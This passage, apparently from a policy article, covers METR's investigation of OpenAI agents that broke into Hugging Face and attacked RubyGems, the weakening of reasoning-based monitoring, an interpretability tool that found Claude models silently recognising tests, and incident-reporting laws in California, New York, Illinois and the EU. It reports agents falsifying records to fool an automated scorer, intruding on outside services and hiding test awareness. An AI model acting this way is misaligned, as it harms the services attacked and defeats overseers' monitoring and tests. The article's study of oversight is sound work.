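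OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR could say whether anything important was missing, and it states that nothing was, apart from the places marked in the text. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. METR admits that its working relationships with AI companies influenced some of the wording, because it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. That is a reasonable worry for an organisation that can investigate only by invitation, but a government investigator with a legal right to the records wouldn't have it.

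One reader made much the same point in a comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong. They wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, by law if companies refuse it. METR itself wants fuller investigations. These would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the company's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

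Officials can't assume they will hear of every incident. Winter (2026) reports in *Suspicious Minds* that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and that independent researchers discovered this only recently.

### Reading what a model writes, and what it doesn't

According to Henry, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the July agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. The system reads the model's written reasoning. Such monitoring costs little to run and often works, but it depends on the model writing down what matters.

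Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies the inside of neural networks, expects monitoring models' written reasoning to work less well as models improve, because more of their thinking will take place internally (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

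Lindsey's team used to aim for a full explanation of a model, which meant breaking it into parts researchers could understand and describing how those parts produce its behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved most of its effort to work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Full explanation has proved difficult, and Lindsey doesn't consider the newer tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025. The people with the best access to these models have put full explanation aside for now, which gives regulators another reason not to make approval depend on it.

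One of the newer tools translates a model's internal numbers into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. The first turns a list of internal numbers, h, into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list:

h → text → h′

Training rewards the pair for making h′ as close as possible to h. A text that lets the second copy rebuild the numbers must contain information about them, and the texts became more informative during training. But training does not directly reward a text for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle come to use a phrase as a private code that misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their main examples by other methods.

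Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. This matters to any authority that relies on tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The tool also helped AI investigators find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, in some cases without its training data. An official could therefore learn something from access to a model's internals alone, if someone competent ran the tool and treated the sentences it produced as leads to check.

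### What companies must tell governments

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on the most powerful general-purpose models. The laws apply to the company that makes the model, whether customers use it as an agent or only to answer questions.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, normally every three months. A company must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must tell a suitable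 authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't give officials a right to run the model.

California defines an incident much more narrowly than NHTSA, which hears within five days about a taxi that needed towing. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a break-in like the one in July injures nobody, the duty to report it probably depends on that last provision. Some of the July agents did falsify their records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI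 and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

New York will require faster reporting. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for the companies it covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, officials depend on what the company tells them and can't insist on testing the model.

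Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar in outline and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further on outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can run the model and read its transcripts might discover that its agents cheat on impossible tasks, which an auditor who sees only documents could miss while confirming that the company follows its own procedures. Who chooses and pays the auditors will also matter, as it did in Gujarat.

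Only the European Union's AI Act gives a regulator a clear power to test a general-purpose model. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the law presumes a systemic risk. The company must also test the model, keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can demand, and report serious incidents to that office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Commission can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access to the model through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can also restrict or recall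 a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In an investigation like METR's, the Commission could demand the experiments that METR couldn't do. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. OpenAI described HPIM as a research model that it didn't intend for production. The Commission could probably have asked to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, but might have had no right to test HPIM, which accounted for the rest. California's summaries cover internal use, but they contain the company's own assessment.

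American law on this could change quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing.
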